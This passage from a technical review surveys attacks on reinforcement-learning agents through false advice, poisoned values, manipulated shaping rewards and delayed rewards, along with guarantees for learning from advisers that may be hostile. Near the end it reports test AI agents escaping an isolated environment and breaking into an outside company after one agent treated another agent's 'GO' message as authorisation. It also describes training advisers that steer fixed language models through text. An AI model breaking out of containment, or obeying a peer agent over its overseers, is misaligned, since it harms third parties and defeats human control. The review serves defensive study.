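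Suppose firm B learns of each random change just before firm A makes it, and changes its own output by half as much in the same direction. When firm A tries producing more, firm B does too, so the price falls further than it would from firm A's extra output alone. Firm A attributes the whole fall to its own decision. In the two-firm market, firm A settles at 45 units and firm B at 67.5, which earns firm B 228 instead of 180.

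The bias equals the effect of firm B's output on firm A's profit, multiplied by how strongly firm B's changes follow firm A's. Making the random changes smaller doesn't remove it. If the deceiver intercepts only three quarters of the changes, the bias is three quarters as strong. In a simulated game about sharing two resources, a deceiver whose signals were noisy and arrived only 75% of the time still shifted the equilibrium and lowered its own costs.

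The victim can easily block this attack by redrawing its random change after the leak, or by privately reversing the change's direction half the time. In the simulation, both measures restored the normal equilibrium, and so did delaying the deceiver's information by one step. These defences break the link between the two agents' experiments, so they don't help against a peer that attacks another way.

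### Hostile teammates

A hostile agent in a trained team can do more harm by drawing its teammates into mistakes than by just acting badly itself. In *Attacking Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Adversarial Minority Influence*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2023) train one agent to draw teammates with fixed policies into such mistakes. The hostile agent doesn't alter its teammates' observations or need access to their networks. It trains in a simulator, where it sees the full state and receives a reward for its own success, and afterwards acts only on its own observations.

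The method measures how much the hostile agent influences each teammate. A common measure is mutual information, which is high when one agent's action helps predict another's next action. An attacker can raise this score without influencing anyone, for instance by turning left whenever its teammate is about to turn left anyway. Li and colleagues therefore remove the part of the measure that rewards such imitation. A second learner finds by trial and error which action by each teammate would hurt the team most in the long run, and the hostile agent tries to make the teammates take those actions.

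Li and colleagues report that the attack worked in StarCraft II, on simulated robots whose parts different agents control, and on a swarm of real robots. They describe the last result as the first successful attack on a real swarm. That result suggests that such behaviour can carry over from a simulator to physical machines, at least when the simulator resembles them closely.

Several hostile teammates can also work together. In Sun and Wang (2026), *Online Security Learning in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems under Hidden Byzantine Attacks*, a central learner plans an action for each member of a team, but an unknown group of them may see the plan and do something else. The learner observes the reward and the next state, but not who disobeyed or what they did. It aims for the policy with the best worst-case return.

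For each state and plan, the hostile group can bring about any outcome that its own actions allow, or any random mixture of such outcomes. The team gains nothing by acting at random if the hostile group sees the plan first, but randomness can help if the group must choose without seeing it. Suppose two agents, one of them hostile, each choose between two actions and earn 1 when their actions match. If the hostile agent sees the other's choice, it can always avoid a match. Otherwise, the honest agent can toss a coin to choose its action and match the hostile agent half the time.

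Sun and Wang prove that a learner can't always find a safe policy, however long it trains. Suppose a hostile teammate behaves harmlessly throughout training, and plans A and B both earn 1 every time. The teammate can ruin one of these plans, but nothing the learner has seen indicates which. Whatever algorithm the learner uses, it will choose the vulnerable plan at least half the time on average in at least one of the two cases.

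They therefore add a term to their guarantee for the total difference between what the team earned and what it would have earned against the worst possible attack. Apart from this term, the expected shortfall in worst-case return grows roughly as H²S√(AK), where H is the number of steps in an episode, S the number of states, A the number of joint actions and K the number of episodes. The extra term is zero if the hostile agents always use the worst possible attack, so the learner is better protected against agents that attack at full strength from the start than against agents that hold back during training.

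The guarantee is far from practical. With ten steps, ten states and sixteen joint actions, the theorem's constants make the guarantee uninformative until the team has played more than 350 billion episodes. The algorithm also needs a planning step for which Sun and Wang give no efficient method.

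## Discounting and how far a false value travels

An attacker can influence a decision by corrupting a reward or value estimate several steps later. How much of the corruption reaches that decision depends on the discount factor, γ. The effect of a single false value shrinks with each step between it and the decision, but the effects add up if the attacker supplies false values at every step.

### One lie, several steps away

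To make the agent at the junction go left, an attacker must lower the value of going right from 1.458 to below 1, a drop of more than 0.458. A false reward on the first step to the right has its full effect, but each further step multiplies the effect by 0.9, so the attacker needs a larger lie:

| Where the attacker lowers the reward | Reduction that makes the routes equal |
|---|---|
| Leaving the junction | 0.458 |
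| Leaving C1 | 0.509 |
| Leaving C2 | 0.565 |
| Leaving C3 | 0.628 |

A lie k steps later must be 1/γᵏ times as large to have the same effect on a decision. To shift the same decision by 0.458 from fifty steps away, the attacker would need a lie of 89 at γ = 0.9, which any range check would catch, but only 0.76 at γ = 0.99. A low γ therefore protects the agent from distant lies, but it makes the agent equally insensitive to real distant rewards.

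### The same lie at every step

Suppose n agents learn a task that never ends, and each uses the average of all n estimates of the next state's value in its learning target, much as in Lei's experiments. One agent always adds b to the estimate it shares but otherwise learns like the rest.

Let e be the amount by which every agent's estimates are too high. The average is then too high by e + b/n, and the target by γ(e + b/n). The estimates settle when the target's error equals their own:

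e = γ(e + b/n), so e = γb / [n(1 − γ)]

With four agents, b = 2 and Lei's discount factor of 0.85, every value settles 2.83 too high. At γ = 0.99 the error is 49.5, although the lie still shifts each average by only 0.5. Each estimate includes the errors of all the states that follow, and a high γ barely discounts them. For the same reason, the factor 1 − γ also appears in the lower threshold for poisoning a tabular learner's rewards.

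These figures exaggerate the difference somewhat, because true values also grow with γ. If the agent can earn at most 1 per step, the highest possible value is 6.7 at γ = 0.85 and 100 at γ = 0.99, so the error is between 40% and 50% of the maximum in both cases. The error also takes longer to build up at the higher γ. If every round of updates moved all estimates fully to their targets, the error would reach half its final size after about five rounds at 0.85 and 69 at 0.99.

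An error of 49.5 changes no decisions if it raises the estimated value of every action equally, because the actions keep the same ranking. The attacker therefore needs a bias that differs between actions. *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning Under Adversarial Manipulations on Cost Signals* (2019) derives the exact conditions that false costs must satisfy for a Q-learning agent to adopt a target policy.

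An attacker can create such a difference by adding b only to reports about states in one region. If the agent can freely enter or leave the region at every step, the false advantage of entering is γb/n, or about 0.43 at γ = 0.85 and 0.50 at γ = 0.99. If entering is irreversible, the advantage is the full 2.83 or 49.5, so the attack is most dangerous for decisions that the agent can't undo.

In a task that ends, even a constant lie can favour one action. Going left at the junction ends the run immediately, so the agent uses no shared estimate of what follows. Going right leads through three squares whose values the agents share, so the lie shifts the value of going right by (0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729)b/n, or 2.44b/n. With four agents, one agent that always reported values 0.76 too low would make left look better.

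### Extra rewards that cancel out

Designers sometimes turn advice into extra reward for reaching promising states. This can go wrong even when the adviser is honest. *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues, 2020) recalls an agent that was supposed to learn to ride a bicycle to a goal but rode in a loop to collect the extra reward repeatedly.

The same could happen at the junction. Suppose the agent can turn back at C1 and receives a bonus of 0.5 each time it arrives there. Walking through to the end is worth 0.5 + 1.458, or 1.96. Going back and forth forever is worth 0.5 / (1 − 0.81), or 2.63, so the agent never finishes.

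Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of extra reward that avoids this. The adviser gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential. When the agent moves from s to s′, it adds the following to its reward:

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

This leaves the best policy unchanged whatever potentials the adviser supplies. To see why, add up the discounted extra rewards over a run through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on:

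[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The term γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels −γΦ(s₁) in the second, and each later pair also cancels. After N steps, only γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀) remains. If the task never ends, the first term shrinks to zero, provided γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded. If the task ends, the designer sets the potential of the final state to zero. Either way, the return of every run from s₀ changes by −Φ(s₀), which does not depend on the agent's actions, so the ranking of policies stays the same.

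For example, a hostile adviser might give the junction a potential of 0 and make the corridor look worse the closer it gets to the reward:

| Move | Potential before and after | F | Discounted F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Junction to C1 | 0, −1 | −0.9 | −0.900 |
| C1 to C2 | −1, −2 | −0.8 | −0.720 |
| C2 to C3 | −2, −3 | −0.7 | −0.567 |
| C3 to the end | −3, 0 | 3.0 | 2.187 |

The last column adds up to zero, so going right is still worth 1.458.

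Ng and colleagues also proved that, without further assumptions about the environment, extra rewards for individual transitions must take this form to guarantee that the best policies stay the same. This guarantee makes it possible to use advisers of uncertain quality. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026), for example, takes its potentials from a model that interprets images and text, and notes that errors in those potentials don't change the best policies.

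### Where the guarantee can fail

The guarantee requires the agent to calculate F itself, using its own γ, because an adviser that could send F directly could send any reward. Leaving γ out of the formula would also break the guarantee. Suppose the adviser gave C1 a potential of 5 and every other state 0. Without γ in the formula, the agent would gain 5 on arriving at C1 and lose 5 on leaving, but the loss would come a step later and be discounted to 4.5. Each visit would yield a net 0.5, and the agent would go back and forth forever, as it did with the simple bonus.

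An attacker can also exploit the end of a run. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two final states. One has a true reward of 100 and a potential of 10, and the other has no reward and a potential of 1,000. The shaped rewards are 100 + 10γ and 1,000γ, so the agent prefers the state with no reward whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1. Grześ had earlier proposed setting F to zero on the last move, but then the potentials of the states just before the end cause the same problem. The potential of the last state itself has to be zero, including when a time limit ends the run.

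The adviser may also revise its potentials during training. The terms still cancel if the potential the agent subtracts on leaving a state is the same one it used on arriving. If the adviser could raise C1's potential to 5 just before the agent arrived and reset it to 0 before the agent left, the agent would keep an extra 4.5. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, warns of a similar mismatch in replay buffers, when the software updates the potential of the state the agent reached but keeps an old one for the state it left. Updating both together restores the cancellation within each batch, although the learner's target still changes whenever the potentials do.

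### Slower learning

Even when the guarantee holds, it does not limit how long the agent takes to find the best policy. Wiewiora (2003) proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a tabular Q-learning agent with these extra rewards makes the same updates as one that receives no extra rewards but starts with Φ(s) added to its Q-values. The two also behave identically if they choose actions by the differences between Q-values, as most agents do. An adviser that supplies Φ therefore controls the learner's starting estimates.

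The best choice is the true value of each state. Every move to the right then gives a shaped reward of zero, and going left gives −0.458. An agent whose estimates start at zero learns that left is worse the first time it goes left.

With the hostile potentials in the table and the same learning rate (α = 0.5), the agent's estimate for going right does not exceed 1 until the eleventh trip, instead of the ninth. Potentials a thousand times larger delay this only until the twenty-fourth trip, because each trip removes a large part of the error. But an agent that already values left at 1 goes right only when it explores. If it does so on one run in twenty, 24 trips take about 480 runs, compared with 180 for nine trips.

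The delay can be much longer if the agent has to explore to find the reward. Wiewiora notes that, when Q-values start too low, the time to find a goal can grow exponentially with the number of states and actions. Suppose an agent in a corridor of ten squares prefers to turn back at each one and continues only one time in twenty. Until those preferences change, it gets through on about one attempt in ten trillion.

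An attacker might not need to rank the states wrongly. In *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Müller and Kudenko (2025) tested potentials that correctly measured closeness to the goal in a grid world, and shifted all of them except those of final states by a constant. This shift changes neither the best policy nor the ranking of the non-final states. But when the agent was rewarded only for reaching the goal, it failed to learn the best policy within 250,000 steps unless the shift matched its starting Q-values. An agent whose Q-values started at 0 needed no shift, while one whose Q-values started at 1 needed those potentials lowered by 1.

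They found similar effects in neural networks. In Cartpole, shifts that added a positive amount to each step's reward kept performance close to zero, while the other shifts they tried helped the agent learn faster than it did without shaping. None of the potentials came from an adversary, so a hostile adviser could probably do more harm than these experiments show.

### Advice about actions

A potential that depends only on the state can't directly express advice such as "go left here". Wiewiora and two colleagues extended the method to potentials that also depend on the action, Φ(s, a). After cancellation, each Q-value is too low by Φ(s, a), which differs between actions, so the agent must add Φ(s, a) back before it compares actions.

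Dynamic potential-based advice (DPBA) was intended to avoid that correction. It accepts any reward function from an expert, learns a potential from it during training, and calculates F from that potential. Its designers argued that the agent had to add back only the starting potential, which they set to zero. Behboudian and colleagues showed that the agent must add back the current potential instead.

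Suppose an expert gives a reward of 1 for going left at the junction. DPBA learns a potential of −1 for left and 0 for right, which raises the Q-value of left from 1 to 2 and leaves right at 1.458. The agent then goes left unless it adds the potentials back to the Q-values. Without this correction, DPBA in effect adds the expert's reward to the real one, which potential-based shaping was meant to prevent.

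Behboudian and colleagues confirmed this in a grid of four squares with an expert that rewarded moves away from the goal. The agent with DPBA never settled on the best policy, even with more exploration, whereas the corrected version did. But with a good expert, the corrected version learned more slowly than an agent with no advice. The potentials of recommended actions kept falling during training, so the agent added back a more negative number than it had used in earlier updates, which discouraged those actions.

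Their alternative, policy invariant explicit shaping (PIES), does not change the rewards. The agent learns one set of values from the environment and another from the advice, and combines them only when it chooses an action. The weight on the advice falls to zero over a fixed number of episodes, much as ADMIRAL-DM phases out its adviser. With PIES, the agent found the best policy in the small grid despite the bad expert, and it learned faster in two larger tasks with good experts.

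However, the researchers adjusted the schedule to the quality of the advice. In the small grid, they phased out the bad expert over five episodes and the good one over fifty. An agent that doesn't know whether its adviser is hostile can't make that choice in advance. *Bandit-Based Policy Invariant Explicit Shaping for Incorporating External Advice in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) points out that a fixed schedule can waste samples on bad advice and underuse good advice.

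### Rewards that arrive late

An attacker can also exploit discounting without falsifying any reward. If the agent had to wait four extra steps for the reward of 2 at the end of the corridor, going right would be worth 2 × 0.9⁷, or 0.96, and left would be the better choice.

Delay can do more damage when the learner credits each reward to its latest action. Suppose runs follow one another without a pause and every reward arrives one step late. When the agent leaves the junction, it receives the final reward of the previous run, whichever way it turns. If it goes right, it then receives nothing for the rest of the run, because the reward of 2 arrives at the start of the next one. Both choices bring the same reward, so the agent cannot learn which is better.

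In *Reward Delay Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Sarkar, Feng and colleagues (2022) studied an attacker who controls the scheduler, the software that decides when each computation runs. This is a realistic concern for robots that calculate rewards from camera images. The attacker could delay each reward by up to eight steps, reorder rewards or drop some, but could not change their values.

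An attacker delayed the rewards of deep Q-learning agents in two Atari games. In Pong, the agents ended up near −21, the lowest possible score, and in Breakout they scored close to zero. Releasing stored rewards at random, or delaying every reward by exactly eight steps, did about as much damage as a trained attack, so the attacker needed no special skill. Agents that had already learned to play also lost their ability when they continued training under attack.

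Imposing a target policy was harder. The attacker wanted the agent to stay still in situations where a well-trained agent would move. Under one simple rule, the attacker released the highest stored reward when the agent preferred to stay still in such a situation, and the lowest when it preferred to move. This rule and a trained attack both succeeded much more often than random delays, but both required the attacker to read the agent's Q-values from memory.

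A range check would not detect any of this, because every reward is genuine. Sarkar and colleagues tested secure time stamps that prevented the attacker from releasing rewards out of order. The attacker could still delay or drop rewards, and the agent still scored around −20 in Pong. Keeping rewards in order does not ensure the learner credits each one to the right action. If each reward carried the number of the step that earned it, the learner could wait for the matching reward before updating. A delay would then slow training without corrupting it, and a dropped reward would leave a detectable gap in the step numbers.

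## What can be guaranteed when advice may be false

Some environments resist false rewards because of their structure, as the test for linear MDPs showed. A designer who can't count on that needs an algorithm that does well with good advice and limits the loss from bad advice. Researchers who study learning-augmented algorithms, which receive predictions of unknown quality, measure these two properties as consistency and robustness. Consistency is how well an algorithm performs when the advice is perfect. Robustness is how well it performs when the advice is as bad as possible, which includes advice from a hostile adviser.

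Suppose an agent scores 10 in an episode if it follows good advice, 0 if it follows bad advice, and 6 if it ignores advice and uses a safe baseline policy. If it follows advice in a random half of its episodes, it averages 8 when the advice is good and 3 when it is bad. If it follows advice in a share λ of episodes, it averages 6 + 4λ with good advice and 6 − 6λ with bad advice, so for each point it would gain with good advice, it would lose 1.5 points with bad advice.

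An agent that sees the result of each episode can do much better. It could follow the advice until the first bad episode and use the baseline from then on. It would earn 10 in every episode if the advice was always good. If the adviser was hostile, the agent would fall at most 6 in total behind one that always used the baseline, however long the adviser gave good advice first, which is an average of at most 0.06 per episode over 100 episodes. The loss would be larger with noisy results, because one bad episode would not prove that the advice was bad.

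### Switching in the middle of an episode

That rule works because every episode starts over. Within an episode, though, an agent that stops trusting its adviser has to follow the baseline from wherever the advice has led it. If the first piece of advice sent it into a pit with no way out, the baseline is useless there.

Mixing advice with a baseline can fail even when both are good. Suppose an agent can reach its goal by walking either way around a lake. The adviser always recommends the eastern route and the baseline takes the western one. If the agent alternates between them at every step, it walks back and forth and never arrives.

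### What Q-values add to a recommendation

Li, Lin and colleagues (*Beyond Black-Box Advice*, 2023) studied an agent that gets a single run of T steps with no reset. Their MDP has costs instead of rewards, and its costs and transitions may change over time. They measure an algorithm by the ratio of its expected total cost to the lowest expected total cost that any policy could achieve. An algorithm is k-consistent if this ratio is at most k when the advice is exact, and l-robust if it is at most l whatever the advice. The agent also has a trusted baseline policy, whose ratio is at most ROB.

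Their algorithm, PROP, treats actions as points in space, such as steering angles. (If there are only a few possible actions, the point is the list of their probabilities.) At each step:

1. The agent measures η, the distance between the adviser's action and the baseline's.
2. It sets a budget R for how far it may depart from the baseline.
3. It takes the action closest to the advice within distance R of the baseline's action.

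If the adviser supplies only actions, R is λη, so the agent moves a share λ of the way from the baseline to the advice. PROP is (1 + O((1 − λ)D))-consistent and (ROB + O(λD))-robust, where D is the size of the action space and O hides constant factors. A higher λ improves consistency and worsens robustness, as in the example with episodes. Li and colleagues prove that this trade-off is unavoidable for PROP with this budget rule, but they don't rule out a better way to use action-only advice.

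If the adviser also supplies Q-values, which here predict the total cost still to come, the agent can compare them with what happens. After each step it calculates

δ = cost just paid + lowest predicted cost from the new state − predicted cost of the action taken

For example, the adviser predicts that an action will lead to a total cost of 5. The agent takes it and pays 1. If the adviser now predicts a further cost of 4, δ is 0. If it predicts 8, δ is 4, and the earlier prediction was too optimistic. The budget becomes

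R = η − (β/L) × (sum of every δ so far)

or zero if that is negative. Here β sets how strongly errors count, and L is the most that the predicted cost can change per unit of change in the action. Accurate advice keeps the sum near zero, so the agent follows it completely. If costs keep exceeding the predictions, the budget shrinks until the agent follows the baseline. The theorem states that PROP is then 1-consistent and (ROB + o(1))-robust for some β, where o(1) vanishes as T grows. In a long run, the agent would thus do almost as well as the better of the adviser and the baseline.

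The theorem assumes that costs are positive and change gradually with the state and action, and that predicted costs change gradually with the action. It also assumes that the effects of early mistakes fade once the agent follows the baseline, which is not true of the pit. If any difference halves at each step, for instance, the effects of one bad action add up to at most twice the initial difference (1 + ½ + ¼ + …).

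Even under these assumptions, the theorem appears too strong. Suppose that at every step the agent picks a number between 0 and 1 and incurs a cost of 2 minus that number. The baseline always picks 1, for a cost of 1. A hostile adviser recommends 0, correctly predicts that this will incur a cost of 2, and falsely predicts that picking 1 would incur a cost of 3. The agent picks 0 and incurs exactly the predicted cost, so δ is always zero and the budget never shrinks. The agent's cost therefore stays at twice the baseline's for the whole run. This example satisfies the stated assumptions, so the robustness guarantee needs a further condition on the advice.

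PROP misses this lie because it tests predictions only for the actions it takes. Occasionally trying the baseline's action would not help under the printed rule, because the cost would be 1 instead of the predicted 3, so δ would be −2, which raises the budget. Counting errors in either direction against the adviser would fix that part of the problem.

### Overrated and underrated actions

*Can Q-Learning be Improved with Advice?* (Golowich and Moitra, 2021) shows why underrating a good action is so harmful. Its tabular agent learns over many episodes of H steps and starts with a predicted Q-value for every state, action and step. Ignoring H and logarithmic factors, the best possible worst-case regret without predictions grows as √(SAT), where S is the number of states, A the number of actions and T the total number of steps.

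Predictions are a distillation of the true Q-values if, in every state, the predicted value of the best action is at least its true value. The agent then has to deal only with the fooling set F, the actions whose predicted values are too high to rule out. F contains every inferior action whose predicted value is at least the true value of the best action, and any best action whose predicted value exceeds its true value. Regret then grows as √(|F|T), with |F| replacing SA, the number of state-action pairs.

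Suppose a task has one state and 100 actions. The best action gives a reward of 1, and the others give slightly less, 1 − Δ. If the only wrong prediction overrates one inferior action, the agent tries that action often enough to discover the error, and its regret is roughly 1/Δ. If the only wrong prediction instead gives the best action the same value as the rest, the agent can't tell from the predictions which action is best, and its regret is roughly 100/Δ, the same as without predictions.

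In this one-state case, Golowich and Moitra's algorithm uses experience to keep a range of plausible values for each action. It moves any prediction outside that range to the nearest edge, then picks the action with the highest adjusted prediction. To guard against predictions that underrate an action, it first ignores them and explores for a share λ of the steps. An MDP needs a more elaborate method because errors compound from step to step, and the agent must decide separately in each state when to stop exploring.

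The regret bound is proportional to √(λSAT) when the predictions are a distillation with an empty fooling set, and to √(SAT/λ) when they are arbitrary. Lowering λ from 1 to 0.01 therefore cuts the bound to a tenth if the predictions are good and multiplies it by ten if they are hostile. Even with hostile predictions, the average loss per step approaches zero as the agent takes more steps. But the full bounds contain a factor of H⁵, which the researchers did not try to reduce. With ten states, two actions, ten steps per episode and λ = 0.01, the bound for arbitrary predictions is uninformative until the agent has taken about 20 trillion steps.

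### Planning with a doubtful prediction

An adviser can also predict how the environment behaves. In a robust MDP, the planner considers a set of possible transition probabilities and looks for the policy with the best worst case over that set. *Plan for the Worst With Advice* (2025) calls this approach overly conservative and adds a predicted set of transition probabilities as advice. Each policy then has two scores, one for the worst case and one for when the prediction is right. The method finds Pareto-optimal policies, for which no alternative improves one score without lowering the other.

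Suppose four policies have these scores:

| Policy | Prediction right | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Trust the prediction | 10 | 0 |
| Mostly trust it | 9 | 4 |
| Hesitate | 7 | 3 |
| Ignore it | 6 | 6 |

"Hesitate" is not Pareto-optimal because "mostly trust it" scores better on both measures. Among the remaining options, the method is to choose the one whose lower score is highest. If each score is expressed as a percentage of the best in its column, that option is "mostly trust it", with 90% and 67%.

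Planning the whole policy avoids the problem with switching, because each policy's score reflects the states it leads to. But the planner needs a set that contains the true transition probabilities. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) objects that learning these probabilities well enough requires observing every failure state that a robust policy is supposed to avoid.

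### Advice that is false some of the time

*Online Algorithms with Unreliable Guidance* (Dallot, Emek and colleagues, 2026) models advice that is sometimes false. At each step, with probability β, an adversary who knows all future inputs replaces the good recommendation with one of its own. Consistency corresponds to perfect advice (β = 0) and robustness to worthless advice (β = 1).

A simple way to add advice to an existing algorithm is "drop or trust blindly". With probability τ, the agent takes the recommended action if the original algorithm could also have chosen it. Otherwise, it acts as the original algorithm would.

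The closest of their problems to an MDP is the uniform metrical task system. The agent occupies one of n states, each new task costs a different amount in each state, and moving between any two states costs 1. They prove that the agent's cost, apart from a fixed amount, is at most the following multiple of the lowest possible cost:

2 × min { 1/(τ(1 − β)) + 1, (1 − τ)hₙ/(1 − τβ)² + 1, n }

Here hₙ is 1 + ½ + ⅓ + … + 1/n. With 1,000 states and τ = 0.5, the bound is:

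| Share of false advice | Bound on cost, as a multiple of the optimum |
|---|---|
| 0% | 6.0 |
| 25% | 7.3 |
| 50% | 10.0 |
| 75% | 18.0 |
| 100% | 31.9 |

Without advice the bound is 17.0, so advice improves the guarantee as long as less than about 73% of it is false.

An attacker who could send only a few lies would save them for the decisions that mattered most rather than send them at random. Dallot and colleagues acknowledge that independent coin tosses are a limitation and say the model suits long sequences of decisions better than one-shot problems.

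Their guarantee holds over every interval of the run, but it compares the agent with the best continuation from the state it has already reached. An agent stuck in the pit would match that benchmark, and the loss would show up only in an interval that included the fall. In a uniform task system the hidden loss is small, because the agent can move to any other state at a cost of 1.

### A choice that cannot be undone

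An agent must choose between two doors, A and B, and can't come back after going through either. Behind one it will earn a reward of 1 at every later step, and behind the other it will earn nothing. One adviser recommends A and another recommends B. The agent knows that one of them is hostile, but both have given equally good advice so far.

There are two possible worlds, one where A is the good door and the first adviser is honest, and another where B is the good door and the second adviser is honest. The agent has seen and heard the same things in both, so any method picks A with the same probability, p, in both. It finds the good door with probability p in the first world and 1 − p in the second. These add up to 1, so the lower of them is at most ½. Tossing a coin achieves this worst-case limit, and no amount of computing power or past experience can raise it. Sun and Wang's proof about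 teammates who behave harmlessly during training uses the same kind of argument.

Philosophers study a similar difficulty, called the novice/2-expert problem, which is how someone without expertise should form beliefs when two experts disagree. *Prediction with expert advice applied to the problem of prediction* (Herrmann, 2022) approaches this problem with the theory of learning from expert advice. That theory normally relies on the experts' track records, but here the two records are equally good, so they cannot help.

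More information would help. With a third adviser, and still only one hostile, the agent could follow the majority. A safe alternative could also help. If the good door were worth 10 in total and the bad door 0, tossing a coin would average 5. A baseline that used neither door and was worth 6 would then be better in the worst case, so the agent should refuse both doors. If the baseline were worth only 4, the agent should toss the coin.

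Over T steps behind the doors, the agent loses an average of at least T/2 in one of the two worlds. Its regret therefore grows in proportion to T, so no algorithm can guarantee regret of order √T in every environment. If the agent could return to the doors after each episode, a wrong choice would affect only one episode. Golowich and Moitra assume such resets.

Work on agents that are never reset usually assumes they can recover from mistakes. *A Multi-Armed Bandit Approach for Online Expert Selection in Markov Decision Processes* (2017) treats each expert's policy as an option to try. Its guarantee requires that an agent following any of these policies can eventually get from every state to every other. *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning via Markov Chain Concentration* (2018) gives a bound of roughly √(t_mix SAT), where the mixing time t_mix measures how long the starting state continues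 to matter. A mistake that takes very long to undo therefore weakens this guarantee almost as much as a permanent one. With ten states, two actions and a million steps, the bound is about 14,000 if t_mix is 10. If t_mix is 50,000, the bound reaches a million, which even an agent that earned nothing would satisfy when rewards lie between 0 and 1.

### When the past fades

If the effects of past actions fade, an agent can cope with rewards that an adversary changes at every step. *Online Markov Decision Processes* (Even-Dar, Kakade and Mansour, 2009) assumes that the agent knows the transition probabilities and sees each step's complete reward function only after that step. The paper compares the agent's average reward with that of the best fixed policy in hindsight.

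One way to solve this is to treat every policy as an expert and give more weight to those that would have done well, but 100 states with two actions each allow more than 10³⁰ policies. Even-Dar and colleagues' algorithm, MDP-E, instead runs a small experts algorithm in each state, with the actions as its experts. After each step, it calculates the Q-values of its current policy under the latest rewards and uses them to update the weights in every state.

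Their mixing condition requires that, whatever policy the agent follows, the difference between any two starting points shrinks by a factor of at least e^(−1/m) at each step. If m is 10, at most 37% of the difference remains after ten steps and less than 1% after fifty. MDP-E also changes its policy slowly, so the agent spends most of its time in the states where its current policy would normally put it. With rewards between 0 and 1, its average reward falls short of the best fixed policy's by at most

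4m² √(ln A / T) + √(3m ln A / T) + 4m/T

The number of states does not appear in the bound, but m strongly affects it. With two actions and m = 10, the shortfall is at most 0.34 after a million steps and 0.034 after a hundred million. With m = 100, the bound is still above 1 after a hundred million steps, so it guarantees nothing.

MDP-E does nearly as well as an honest adviser who follows a fixed policy, without using any advice. But it assumes that the agent knows the transitions and sees every reward, and such an agent hardly needs advice.

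The guarantee also holds only if the transitions stay fixed while the rewards change. The same researchers had shown in *Experts in a Markov Decision Process* (2004) that the problem becomes computationally hard if the transitions change too. In *Online Learning in Markov Decision Processes with Adversarially Chosen Transition Probability Distributions* (2013), Abbasi-Yadkori, Bartlett and Szepesvári still obtained regret that grows as √T in that case, provided a mixing condition holds. Their method is efficient only when comparing against a limited number of policies. *Dynamic Regret of Online Markov Decision Processes* (2022) describes mixing as a standard requirement in this field.

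### Advisers in an environment that reacts

An agent that does not know the transitions has to follow an adviser to find out how good the advice is, and a short trial can be misleading. Suppose a peer opens the gate in the corridor only if the agent went right on its previous run. One adviser always recommends left, worth 1, and the other always recommends right, worth 1.458 if the gate is open and nothing if it is shut. An agent that switches advisers after every run finds the gate shut each time it goes right, so the second adviser looks useless. If it follows each adviser for several runs in a row, the gate is shut only on the first run to the right. Over four runs, going right averages 1.09, more than going left.

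de Farias and Megiddo (2004), in *Exploration-Exploitation Tradeoffs for Experts Algorithms in Reactive Environments*, build their method on such longer trials. The agent records the average reward it has earned with each adviser. It usually follows the one with the best record, but sometimes picks one at random. The more often it has followed an adviser, the longer it stays with that adviser the next time. If the agent explores less and less often but never stops, its long-run average reward is at least as high as the best that any adviser reliably achieves in that run.

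A hostile adviser can still exploit a good record. Suppose an agent has earned an average of 10 over 1,000 runs with one adviser, and another adviser reliably provides 6. If the first adviser's advice then earns nothing, its average stays above 6 for about 667 more runs, so the agent keeps following it. The guarantee still holds because the agent has averaged 6 overall, but the agent has lost everything it gained by choosing the first adviser over the second.

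Doing all the exploration at the start gives the best bound for a fixed number of trials, but the agent then can't adapt to later changes. Exploring at a constant rate lets it keep checking the alternatives, but causes a small permanent loss.

de Farias and Megiddo accept that in some environments every non-trivial learner must make fatal mistakes. They therefore define an adviser's value as the average reward that its advice can secure in the long run from any point, whatever happened before. At the two doors, this value is zero for both advisers, because neither can help an agent that has already taken the wrong door. An agent that chooses wrongly and earns nothing for the rest of its life still does as well as this definition requires.

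## Language-model agents that take advice

The learners described so far change their behaviour by updating stored numbers, such as Q-values or network parameters. Developers train language models partly by reinforcement learning, but a model's parameters usually stay fixed once it is in use. The model receives advice as text, along with its instructions and everything else it has read during the task, and this text can change its next action without changing its parameters. BRNES gave advice a weight of 0.15 at each step, and TriTrust-PBRL learned a trust value for each expert. A language-model agent normally has no such number for its designer to set, so a message's influence depends on the model's tendency to rely on its source. Poisoned preference data could change that tendency during training, but an attacker who can only send text has to exploit the tendency the model already has.

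Text alone can influence a fixed language model reliably enough for an adviser to learn to steer it. *AdviSD* (Agrawal, Cui and colleagues, 2026) used reinforcement learning to train a small adviser that guides a language model without changing its parameters. The adviser also worked with other versions of the model and with other model families. McMahan and colleagues' result about fixed policies explains why an adviser can learn to do this. The adviser faces an ordinary MDP if the state includes the conversation so far. Agrawal and colleagues rewarded their adviser for helping the model, but an attacker could use the same method to train a harmful one.

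*Under the Influence* (Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2026) recounts a case from July 2026, when OpenAI models under test escaped from an isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. One agent had reasoned that it should not attack an outside company, but then another agent wrote "GO" on a shared message board and set a six-minute deadline. The first agent treated this as authorisation and ran the code.

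### Good and bad advisers in three tasks

Robinson and colleagues measured vigilance, the ability to use good advice and reject bad advice, in three tasks:

- **Web navigation:** the agent follows links to find a safe download of a video game and must avoid pages that carry viruses. It sees only the pages around it. The researchers built four of these tasks from real websites.
- **Online shopping:** the agent picks the best of four listings for an item, one of which is a scam. There were ten tasks, all with real listings.
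- **Code merging:** the agent picks one of four proposed changes to a program. One fixes a security flaw, and the others only appear to fix it or add new flaws. There were ten tasks, and the agent could not run the code.

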